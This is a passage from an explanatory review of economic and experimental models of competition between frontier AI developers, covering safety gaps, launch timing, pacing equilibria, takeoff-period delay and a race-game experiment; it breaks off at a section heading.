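With e = 1, a gap of 0.2 leads to a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.8 leads to a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance. If the leader with the smaller gap chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing 0.29. The second team would prefer the resulting 29% chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, where the second team cannot overtake it even with no precautions. With the larger gap, the leader reaches that point at 0.8.

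The formula matches the one in the original paper and the restatement in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021). The average risks are also consistent with it. If n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, average safety should therefore be 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, which correspond to disaster risks of 67% and 83% under the paper's formula.

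In this model, a gap of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so the effect of a lead depends on its length relative to the time safety takes. If complete safety took ten months, OpenAI's one-month lead over Anthropic in February 2026 would be a gap of 0.1, and its five-month lead in April would be a gap of 0.5. How long a developer has been in first place makes no difference in the model.

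### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities.

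A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether a small cut in safety will change the result. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but also adds risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. At full safety, the gain and the loss cancel out. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it would probably be beaten if it were careful. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows it will lose if it is careful.

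This result has an exception, which is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. But the result still suggests that public rankings can make development less safe by showing developers how close their rivals are. Without rankings, developers could still learn much of this from each other's products, and secrecy would make it harder for them to trust one another.

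### More firms, more speed

Teams in Armstrong's model can't change their capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone, but it delays AGI.

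If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. A simple contest can show why, although the paper's equations may use a different one. In this contest, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one firm becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% in a race between two equal firms and by about 0.9% in a race between ten. The increase is smaller with two firms because each accounts for half of the total speed, so a firm that speeds up also noticeably raises the total against which its share is measured. With more firms, each gets a larger proportional gain from moving resources from safety to speed.

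Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose that success is worth $100 billion to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −$20 billion. Losing is worth −$80 billion, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that the authors think this may help explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster, call for regulation and still invest billions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

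The critical size also determines whether richer firms are safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market it also makes AGI safer, because firms can invest in both speed and safety, but in a large market it makes AGI more dangerous.

A new developer usually brings new money and chips, so dividing a fixed pool describes the industry imperfectly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives each additional developer its own computing capacity. The probability of catastrophe still rises, from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. That agreement on direction is more informative than the figures, which are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that three competing developers would produce it.

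### Launching too early and waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms launch instead of how much they spend on safety. Each of two firms can launch immediately, or test in the first period and launch in the second. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its owner pays a liability and withdraws it. A firm that launches a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when its rival launches later.

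For example, suppose the market is worth $1 billion in each period and the liability is $1.1 billion. Each product has an independent 50% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch every fault. In the first period, an immediate launch loses an average of $50 million (0.5 × $1 billion − 0.5 × $1.1 billion) and reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. The two firms together do best by waiting. The table below uses the formulas of Choi and colleagues to give one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

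| Share an early firm keeps | Both wait | Both launch early | It launches alone | It waits alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375 | 350 | 400 | 300 | Both launch early |
| 66% | 375 | 350 | 365 | 335 | Both wait or both launch early |
| 54% | 375 | 350 | 335 | 365 | Both wait |

At 80%, launching early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms launch early and end up poorer. At 66%, a firm launches early only if it expects its rival to, and the paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. At 54%, there is no race.

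The opposite failure, in which both firms wait, occurs when tests are unreliable and the two products are very similar, because each firm can then learn from its rival's launch. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and tests catch only 75% of faults. The firm that launches first keeps 55% of the market, and the liability is $1 billion. A firm expects $180 million if its rival goes first, but only $20 million if it goes first. Both therefore wait and expect $69 million each, although they would expect $100 million each if both launched.

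This is bad for the firms' owners, but not necessarily for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe product could do enough harm to society, and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off when neither firm launches early. Waiting too long is therefore a problem mainly for products whose faults are limited and show up only in use.

### What happens when rivals can copy a lead

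Fast copying should make being first less valuable. In the example above, cutting the early firm's market share from 80% to 54% was enough to end the race. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product.

Gan gets the same result in a longer race. With three developers, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by 2.5 against each rival. If a head start counted half as much, the developers would cut research from 50% of their computing capacity to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If they all published their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that is best for the industry as a whole. Publishing after a delay would bring back part of the race.

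But copying also narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals, which makes the leader less safe in Armstrong's model. If copying cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 and, because the runner-up soon gets a share of the market, cuts e from 1 to 0.5, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4. To keep safety at 0.8, e would have to fall to 0.25. Copying makes the leader safer only if it reduces the value of winning by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

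Deliberately sharing the prize avoids this problem. Bova and colleagues analyse a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If developers pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, e falls by half while the gap stays the same, so the leader's safety doubles, up to a maximum of 1.

The value of e is hard to estimate for today's developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each regained the lead after losing it, which suggests that a developer beaten to one launch loses much less than the whole prize. If the first company to automate AI research could stay ahead permanently, e would be close to 1 in that race, and small gaps between developers would be dangerous.

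Copying also reduces the profits that could pay for safety. Gan's model can't show this effect because the developers' goals in it don't include customer revenue. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, losing resources makes firms more dangerous when the industry has few firms and less dangerous when it has many. Cheap copies could therefore reduce safety in an industry of three well-funded developers and improve it somewhat in a crowded one.

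The private return on safety research also falls when rivals can copy the results quickly. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on a better way to detect dangerous requests. The method might bring in $150 million of extra business if it stayed exclusive for two years, but only $40 million if rivals copied it within months. A developer that expects quick copying won't fund the work, even if the method would be worth $300 million to the industry and the public together. Each company would rather wait for another to do the research. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count such free-riding on the leader's research among the advantages of arriving late. It gives developers less reason to race, but also less reason to do research that others could copy.

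Unlike with other research, a developer can benefit when its rivals copy its safety methods. In Armstrong's model the losers get (1 − e)s, so unless e is 1, they are better off when the winner is safer. This gives developers a good reason to share methods they already have, but a weaker reason to pay for new ones, since the developer bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

### Three doubtful assumptions

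Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan all assume that the race ends with one prize. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite endpoint speculative and think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The leading company has changed nine times since early 2024 with no final winner, which looks more like a perpetual race. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small, but they can also reward or punish each other's earlier behaviour. They can't do this in a model where each firm chooses safety only once.

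In these models, safety and speed are also substitutes. But some safety work, such as alignment training, helps companies sell their AI systems. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that safety work adds less to speed than other uses of the money. Competition would then threaten only the safety work that isn't profitable, such as filters against misuse.

Spending more on safety can also encourage developers to move faster. When Gan raised every developer's safety share in the model from 5% to 25% of computing capacity, the developers increased research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%, so a rule that requires safety spending but doesn't limit speed may reduce risk less than it appears to.

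The assumption that firms know the risk is probably the least realistic. Armstrong's teams choose their exact probability of disaster, but Askell and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the expected harm of an AI system well, and that an overconfident company may invest too little in safety without meaning to. In the launch example, a firm that puts the chance of a fault at 40% instead of 50% expects an immediate launch to earn $160 million in the first period instead of losing $50 million. It will launch early even without a rival. Better tests might correct that mistake, but a longer lead would not.

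### When companies would cooperate

Askell and colleagues describe a choice between cooperating, which means keeping safety at an acceptable level, and defecting. If a company believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. Cooperation becomes more likely under five conditions:

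| Condition | Meaning | Change in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | Higher p |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | Higher a |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | Higher b |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone gains little | Lower c |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if both cut corners | Lower d |

The launch example shows how the conditions interact if waiting is treated as cooperation. When a firm that launches early keeps 80% of the market, launching early is the better choice even if its rival is certain to wait, so no amount of trust is enough. At 66%, a firm should wait if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. Trust therefore matters only once the advantage of moving first is small enough. Raising liability from $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion would also make waiting the better choice,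 whatever the rival did, even if the early firm kept 80% of the market.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each then gains more by cutting corners alone.

The models differ on what one company can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm convincingly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one developer slows its rivals only if the prize is large compared with what each developer would keep without the prize. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up, and in the main calibration with three developers they don't respond at all. Greater restraint does slow them, but only partly, so it reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone.

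## Models in which firms react to each other over time

Frontier developers can see each other's launches and change their plans, unlike firms in models where each firm chooses only once. Economists studied this kind of rivalry long before modern AI, mainly through models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets a patent and the others get nothing.

### When the firm behind gives up

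Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied when a patent race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. They found that, under some conditions, an arbitrarily small head start can drive out every rival. Suppose two firms each need exactly 20 months of work to get the same patent, and A starts a day before B. If both work at full speed, B will finish a day late and get nothing for 20 months of spending, so it is better off quitting at once. A can then slow down, because it can speed up again if B comes back.

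The result depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. Suppose instead that the discovery takes a series of breakthroughs, and that both firms are equally likely to make the next one. A needs one more and B needs two, so B wins only if it makes the next two, a 1 in 4 chance. If the patent is worth $1 billion, B should carry on as long as it expects to spend less than $250 million. If B needed five breakthroughs, its chance would be only 1 in 32, worth about $31 million, and it would probably quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers also studied how falling behind discourages a firm.

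In some models, the first company to get ahead stays ahead and its rivals give up, so the lead hardly ever changes. Frontier AI has so far been closer to the models with leapfrogging, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each regained a lost lead. In those models, the company behind has good reason to keep spending and the leader can't relax. The pressure comes from the chance of being overtaken, so a leader whose rivals are one breakthrough away is under the same pressure even if it stays in front for a year.

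A patent race is an imperfect model of AI development because coming second in AI can still pay well. Meta and the Chinese developers have kept going without ever leading the Epoch Capabilities Index, so we can infer little about a company's chance of winning from its decision to stay in the race. However, automated research could let the leader pull away for good.

### A race above a safety threshold

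In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. Disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which it happens if it hasn't already.

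Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms start level at the threshold, discount future profits at rate r and face a constant hazard above the threshold, the two courses are worth the following multiples of current annual profit:

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

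both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.5, all per year, pacing is worth 1/0.075, or 13.3 years of current profit. Racing would be worth 20 years of current profit if there were no danger, 13.3 at a hazard of 0.025 and 12.5 at a hazard of 0.03. Both firms are therefore better off pacing once the hazard exceeds 2.5% a year. This threshold equals the growth they give up by pacing, since at half speed their profits grow by 2.5% a year instead of 5%.

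To see whether the firms would actually pace, we need separate values for α and β. The next table shows what one firm gets if neither firm ever changes its speed, using α = 0.12, β = 0.07 and a hazard of 3% a year.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Firm races | 22.2 | 12.5 |

If the firms could choose their speeds only once, each would race whatever the other did, and both would get 12.5 instead of the 13.3 they would get by pacing. When they can react to each other, a firm that starts racing can't expect 22.2. If its rival sees this at once and races too, the firm gets only 12.5, so it does better to keep pacing. Pacing is then an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

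But racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 7.1 and doesn't make the world safer, because the rival sets the frontier. Pacing is possible because both firms would earn more that way, but each firm also has to expect the other to respond to restraint by holding back too.

Fudenberg and Koh found three regions, which have the following boundaries when the hazard above the threshold is constant.

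| Hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 2.5% a year |
| Between the two boundaries | Racing or pacing | 2.5% to 6% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 6% a year |

The upper boundary is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A firm that slows down alone loses half of the 12% growth from its own progress while its rival continues at full speed. If the hazard is higher than that loss, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed in all circumstances.

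Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because the safe pace is then closer to full speed. At g = 0.8 they fall to 1% and 2.4%, so only pacing remains at a hazard of 3%. At g = 0.2 they rise to 4% and 9.6%, so only racing remains at that hazard. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold, because the worst danger then comes later. Fudenberg and Koh proved for a much wider class of profit formulas that firms can sustain pacing exactly when each would earn at least as much from it as from a race, provided the hazard stays below a ceiling.

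The starting position matters too. With the numbers in the example, two firms that are level would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if they were less than about seven months of full-speed progress above the threshold, and the wait would last up to 15 months. If they were further above it, they would keep racing, because they would lose more from the delay than they gained.

This model leaves out safety spending, because the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. The results therefore apply to delay, and only indirectly to budgets. If developers could pay to speed up safety research, their spending would also make restraint easier for everyone, including their rivals.

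Both firms also have the same top speed, so a firm that loses the lead can regain it only if the other slows down. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may wait for the follower to catch up before both continue together, but if the firms race, a gap is permanent. Real developers have overtaken each other repeatedly, which should make breaking away less rewarding than in the model and pacing somewhat easier to sustain. But the chance to overtake also gives the follower more reason to race, and Fudenberg and Koh don't work out which effect is larger.

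### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing depends on firms responding quickly when one breaks away, and they can't respond to a model they don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys its models, after a fixed lag. A firm could then race for the whole lag before its rival noticed. Even if the rival then raced too, it would never close the gap.

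In the example with a hazard of 3%, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about two years. At 2.6%, barely above the lower boundary, the limit is less than five months, and at 4% it is nearly seven years. The limit also depends on how many customers a lead takes from the rival. If α is 0.55 and β is 0.50, which leaves their difference unchanged, a lag of just over three months destroys pacing at a hazard of 3%. Above the upper boundary, pacing survives any lag.

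An AI system that a developer uses internally for months before release therefore makes mutual restraint harder, even if everyone knows that such systems exist. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their internal research and report on it before release. In their model, a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, so they leave out another reason for outside tracking, which is that systems may be dangerous while they are only used internally.

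When firms can respond to each other over time, knowing a rival's capabilities lets them check that it is holding back. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, but in their model, a leader that sees a close rival can only stay in front by cutting safety. Public rankings could encourage either risk-taking or restraint, depending on whether developers use them to decide when to speed up or to check that rivals are holding back.

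*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows how much the outcome depends on whether a firm can reverse a decision to stop. It assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. Suppose that profits respond to progress as in the first example, with α = 0.12 and β = 0.07, and that the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points with each year of development. The firms would do best to stop together after two and a half years, with a 6% chance of disaster by then. But until the hazard reaches 12%, each would rather continue even if the other stopped. They therefore stop after six years, with a 30% chance of disaster.

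Even so, the firms eventually stop racing as long as each sees at once what the other does. In the later model, level firms can race for ever even with perfect information. The results probably differ because a firm that has paused can start again and so remains a threat, unlike one that has stopped for good. If so, restraint that is hard to reverse should slow a rival more than a pause that the developer can end at will.

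Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens when firms suspect that their rival would never stop, and are slow to learn of it if the rival does. In a version where stopping together would be best from the outset, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

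When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to start. With faster detection, each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither goes first. An immediate stop becomes possible again only when detection becomes faster still.

### What a month of delay is worth

These models show when firms would slow down, but not how much difference slowing down would make. Gan quantified this with a model of three developers during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer anticipates the others' choices when it decides what share of its computing capacity to devote to capability research, then keeps that share throughout. Danger, safety knowledge and computing capacity change over time, but the developers don't react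 to each other along the way.

Slowing down has two opposite effects on risk. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people are exposed to each level's models for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from a month's delay the value of a month. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period, so a chance of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. At the racing pace, a month's delay lowers H by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net reduction of 0.083 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73% if all three developers delay.

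Developers that decide together lose 0.25% of their future value per month of delay, because the payoff arrives later. They should therefore keep delaying as long as another month would lower H by more than 0.0025. A developer that decides alone loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% because its chance of winning the commercial prize falls. Its delay also removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, because the other two developers carry on. It will therefore accept another month only if a month of joint delay would lower H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083, which is 33 times the threshold for developers that decide together.

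As a result, the three developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their total expected profit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The rule is extreme: it cuts capability research from 50% of computing capacity to 0.06%. Progress continues at that level only because Gan assumes that capacity doubles every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times larger after 69 months. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, capability research would get 7.7% of capacity and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

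### How much the contest for first place explains

Developers in this model race for two reasons besides impatience. Arriving first improves their chance of the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan removed these causes one at a time. Removing the reward for arriving first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if each developer first takes full account of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the reward for arriving first closes the remaining 39% of the difference. Averaged over the two orders, that reward accounts for 65% of the difference.

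The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates takes more risk for any given prize. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and ignoring shared danger becomes the larger cause.

Gan had no data on how much real developers value being ahead, so none of these percentages measures it. Gan instead chose the contest strength that would make three developers put exactly half of their capacity into research. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race if developers understood the risk and responded to it rationally. A developer that underestimated the danger would race just as fast in a much weaker contest.

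Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the same restraint by all three. If one cuts research to 0.06% of its capacity, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder cut, to 10%, lowers the chance to 68% if one developer makes it and to 52% if all three do. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down, even though rivals can react in their model and can't in Gan's.

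Publishing all capability findings immediately slows developers as much as the common rule does, because it removes both causes of the race. It ends the contest, and it makes each developer's research advance one shared frontier, so each bears the consequences of its own speed in the same proportion as it gains from them. Average research falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest were removed.

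Real publication would fall short of this even without delays, because a developer can keep its best work private. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, which Gan leaves out. Disclosing how much computing capacity goes to safety would not have the same effect, because it would not stop anyone from getting ahead.

### Borrowed figures and weak points

Gan borrowed the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan also took from it the three frontier companies, the 18-month takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe of about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. All these figures are judgments about a hypothetical future.

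The 40% figure matters most because it determines how useful safety research is. Gan treated it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, although the AI Futures Project did not describe it that way. In this model, if safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule.

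The direction of the main result is fairly robust. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, racing was always riskier than the common rule, and removing the contest before anything else closed 69% to 96% of the difference in risk. When the strength of the contest was held constant, shorter takeoff periods made developers race harder. The size of the effect is much less certain, as the fall in the contest's average share from 65% to 44% suggests.

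The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In either case, no strength of contest makes developers choose to put half their capacity into research. They would race faster than assumed even with no prize for arriving first, because each bears only a third of a fairly small danger. Longer leads would then do little to slow them.

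Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the danger from AI, which is below that limit. Those surveys didn't cover a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, so they don't rule out the higher figures. But they do show that experts disagree widely about the danger, and the importance of the contest depends on it.

All of these models of AI competition appeared as working papers in the second half of 2026, so other economists have had little time to test them. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and takes responsibility for having checked the output. The papers' findings are also less independent than they look, because the papers start from similar assumptions about profit-seeking firms that know the hazard.

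### Customers or research

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take computing capacity from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from the chips that answer customers' requests with taking it from the chips used for capability research. In the baseline, the developer gives 45% of its capacity to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety.

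Taking chips from customers worsens their service now but delays nothing. Taking them from research slows progress, which also gives safety researchers more time, so each chip taken from research reduces the hazard by 25% more than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the takeoff, when the developer no longer needs its research chips. If customers can use those chips at once, their share will jump from 45% to 95%, so delaying that jump deprives them of a lot of service. In this case, for the same loss of customer service, taking chips from customers reduces the hazard by about a third more than taking them from research. If customers can't use the freed chips, taking chips from research reduces the hazard more, by a similar margin. The two options are equally effective when customers end up with 63.5% of all chips.

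That threshold depends on several assumptions. If capability research already takes more than about 64% of the developer's capacity, cutting it causes so little delay that it is the better place to take capacity from, however much customers can use. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that the company may be in this position, although the relevant figure also includes free users and internal work. The answer also depends on how quickly customers lose interest in extra capacity, which is hard to measure, but not on whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%.

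The timing of safety research makes a large difference. Suppose the developer can reduce service to its customers by about two months' worth over the whole 18-month takeoff. Spreading that reduction evenly raises the share of capacity spent on safety from 5% to 15% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. With the same total loss of service, the chance falls to 51% if the developer instead puts more than a third of its capacity into safety at the start and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5% after about 15 months, when its models are halfway to the final level of capability. Starting early helps because knowledge gained early reduces risk throughout the rest of the takeoff, and because customers lose least at the start, when models are weakest and chips are scarcest. This advantage could disappear if safety research became much more productive with stronger models.

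Gan considers only one developer and represents its rivals by capping any delay at 12 months. A developer worried about losing its lead would have a further reason to take the chips from customers, because it would lose revenue but its capabilities would still advance on schedule. If freed chips are of no use to customers, the best constant plan cuts research from 50% to 41%, which delays the end of the takeoff by about five weeks. OpenAI's one-month lead over Anthropic in February 2026 would not quite have covered that delay, but its five-month lead in April would have.

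## Experiments and evidence from other industries

Real people may not behave like the calculating firms in formal models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play companies racing to develop a technology.

### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited the volunteers online and paired them at random. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately earned them more points. The table shows the points a player earned from one round.

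| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

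Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that participants would make more Safe choices with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time under either cap, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict their play in the race. A group with a cap of 10%, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time, so a very low risk made some difference.

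The theory behind the game had implied a much larger effect. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. If unsafe development is s times as fast and a large prize is close, the players do best as a group by being safe when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe strategies spread only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, so Unsafe play should be common at 60% risk and rare at 90%.

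The payoffs help explain why the cap had so little effect on real players. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and the cap is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99, while the rival gets only 8.6. If the rival also chooses Unsafe once, the players tie again and each can expect 54. Even at the highest cap, a player gains on average by taking a little more risk than the rival, who then gains by matching it.

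### Reactions to the rival and to the score

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals' moves. Among participants who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Among those who had just played Unsafe, the same estimates imply that a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

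The size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient is only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the latest move.

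The effect of the score is harder to interpret because it depends on what both players did in the previous round. The next table, calculated from the coefficients in the fullest regression, shows how the odds of playing Unsafe change for each step a player is ahead.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
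| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

After a Safe move, players became more cautious the further ahead they were, and those who were behind took more risks. After an Unsafe move, the pattern was reversed. Only the first of these estimates is a single coefficient (−0.296, p = 0.048), while the others are sums of several uncertain coefficients. The first also stops being significant when the regression omits the player's first-round move. In simpler regressions without interactions between the score and the last moves, being ahead doesn't reduce Unsafe play. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

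The comparison between leaders and laggards is also partly a comparison between bold and cautious people. Both players start level and move at least one step per round, so a player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival. A one-step lead means exactly two more Unsafe moves. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of being bold.

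The rules may also encourage laggards to take risks, because only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. Someone who is sure to lose can play Unsafe and collect the higher payment without that risk. An AI developer in fourth place doesn't have this protection, since its model can still injure someone and the victim can sue.

Other experiments support the idea that people gamble when they are behind. In their review of earlier contest experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the rules and with earlier wins and losses. The race game gave players no reason to quit, but some models of patent races predict that a firm far behind will give up.

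Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who copy successful strategies, including a strategy of starting with Unsafe and then repeating the rival's last move. The simulation reproduces the differences between the three caps, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing the data. The simulation also fits best when players hardly respond to earnings. At those settings, a player comparing two strategies adopts the one that earned 10 points more only 52.5% of the time.

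### From volunteers to companies

The experiment can't show that competition made participants less careful, because every participant had one rival and the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk. To measure the effect of competition, they would also have needed participants with no rival or with several.

The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could also hurt careful rivals and the public. In a mathematical model, Han and colleagues found that sharing the damage or adding more players made little difference to their main results. But real people may be more careful when others could suffer, or less careful because they would bear only part of the damage.

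The stakes were also small, with participants earning a bonus of at most £5 for a session of about 20 minutes. A frontier developer risks billions of dollars, has a reputation to protect, and employs lawyers and safety staff. Models in which firms slow down together require developers to watch and copy each other's conduct, and the experiment makes that behavior more plausible. But it is weak evidence about how much a company would cut testing to regain a lead.

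### Scientists racing to publish

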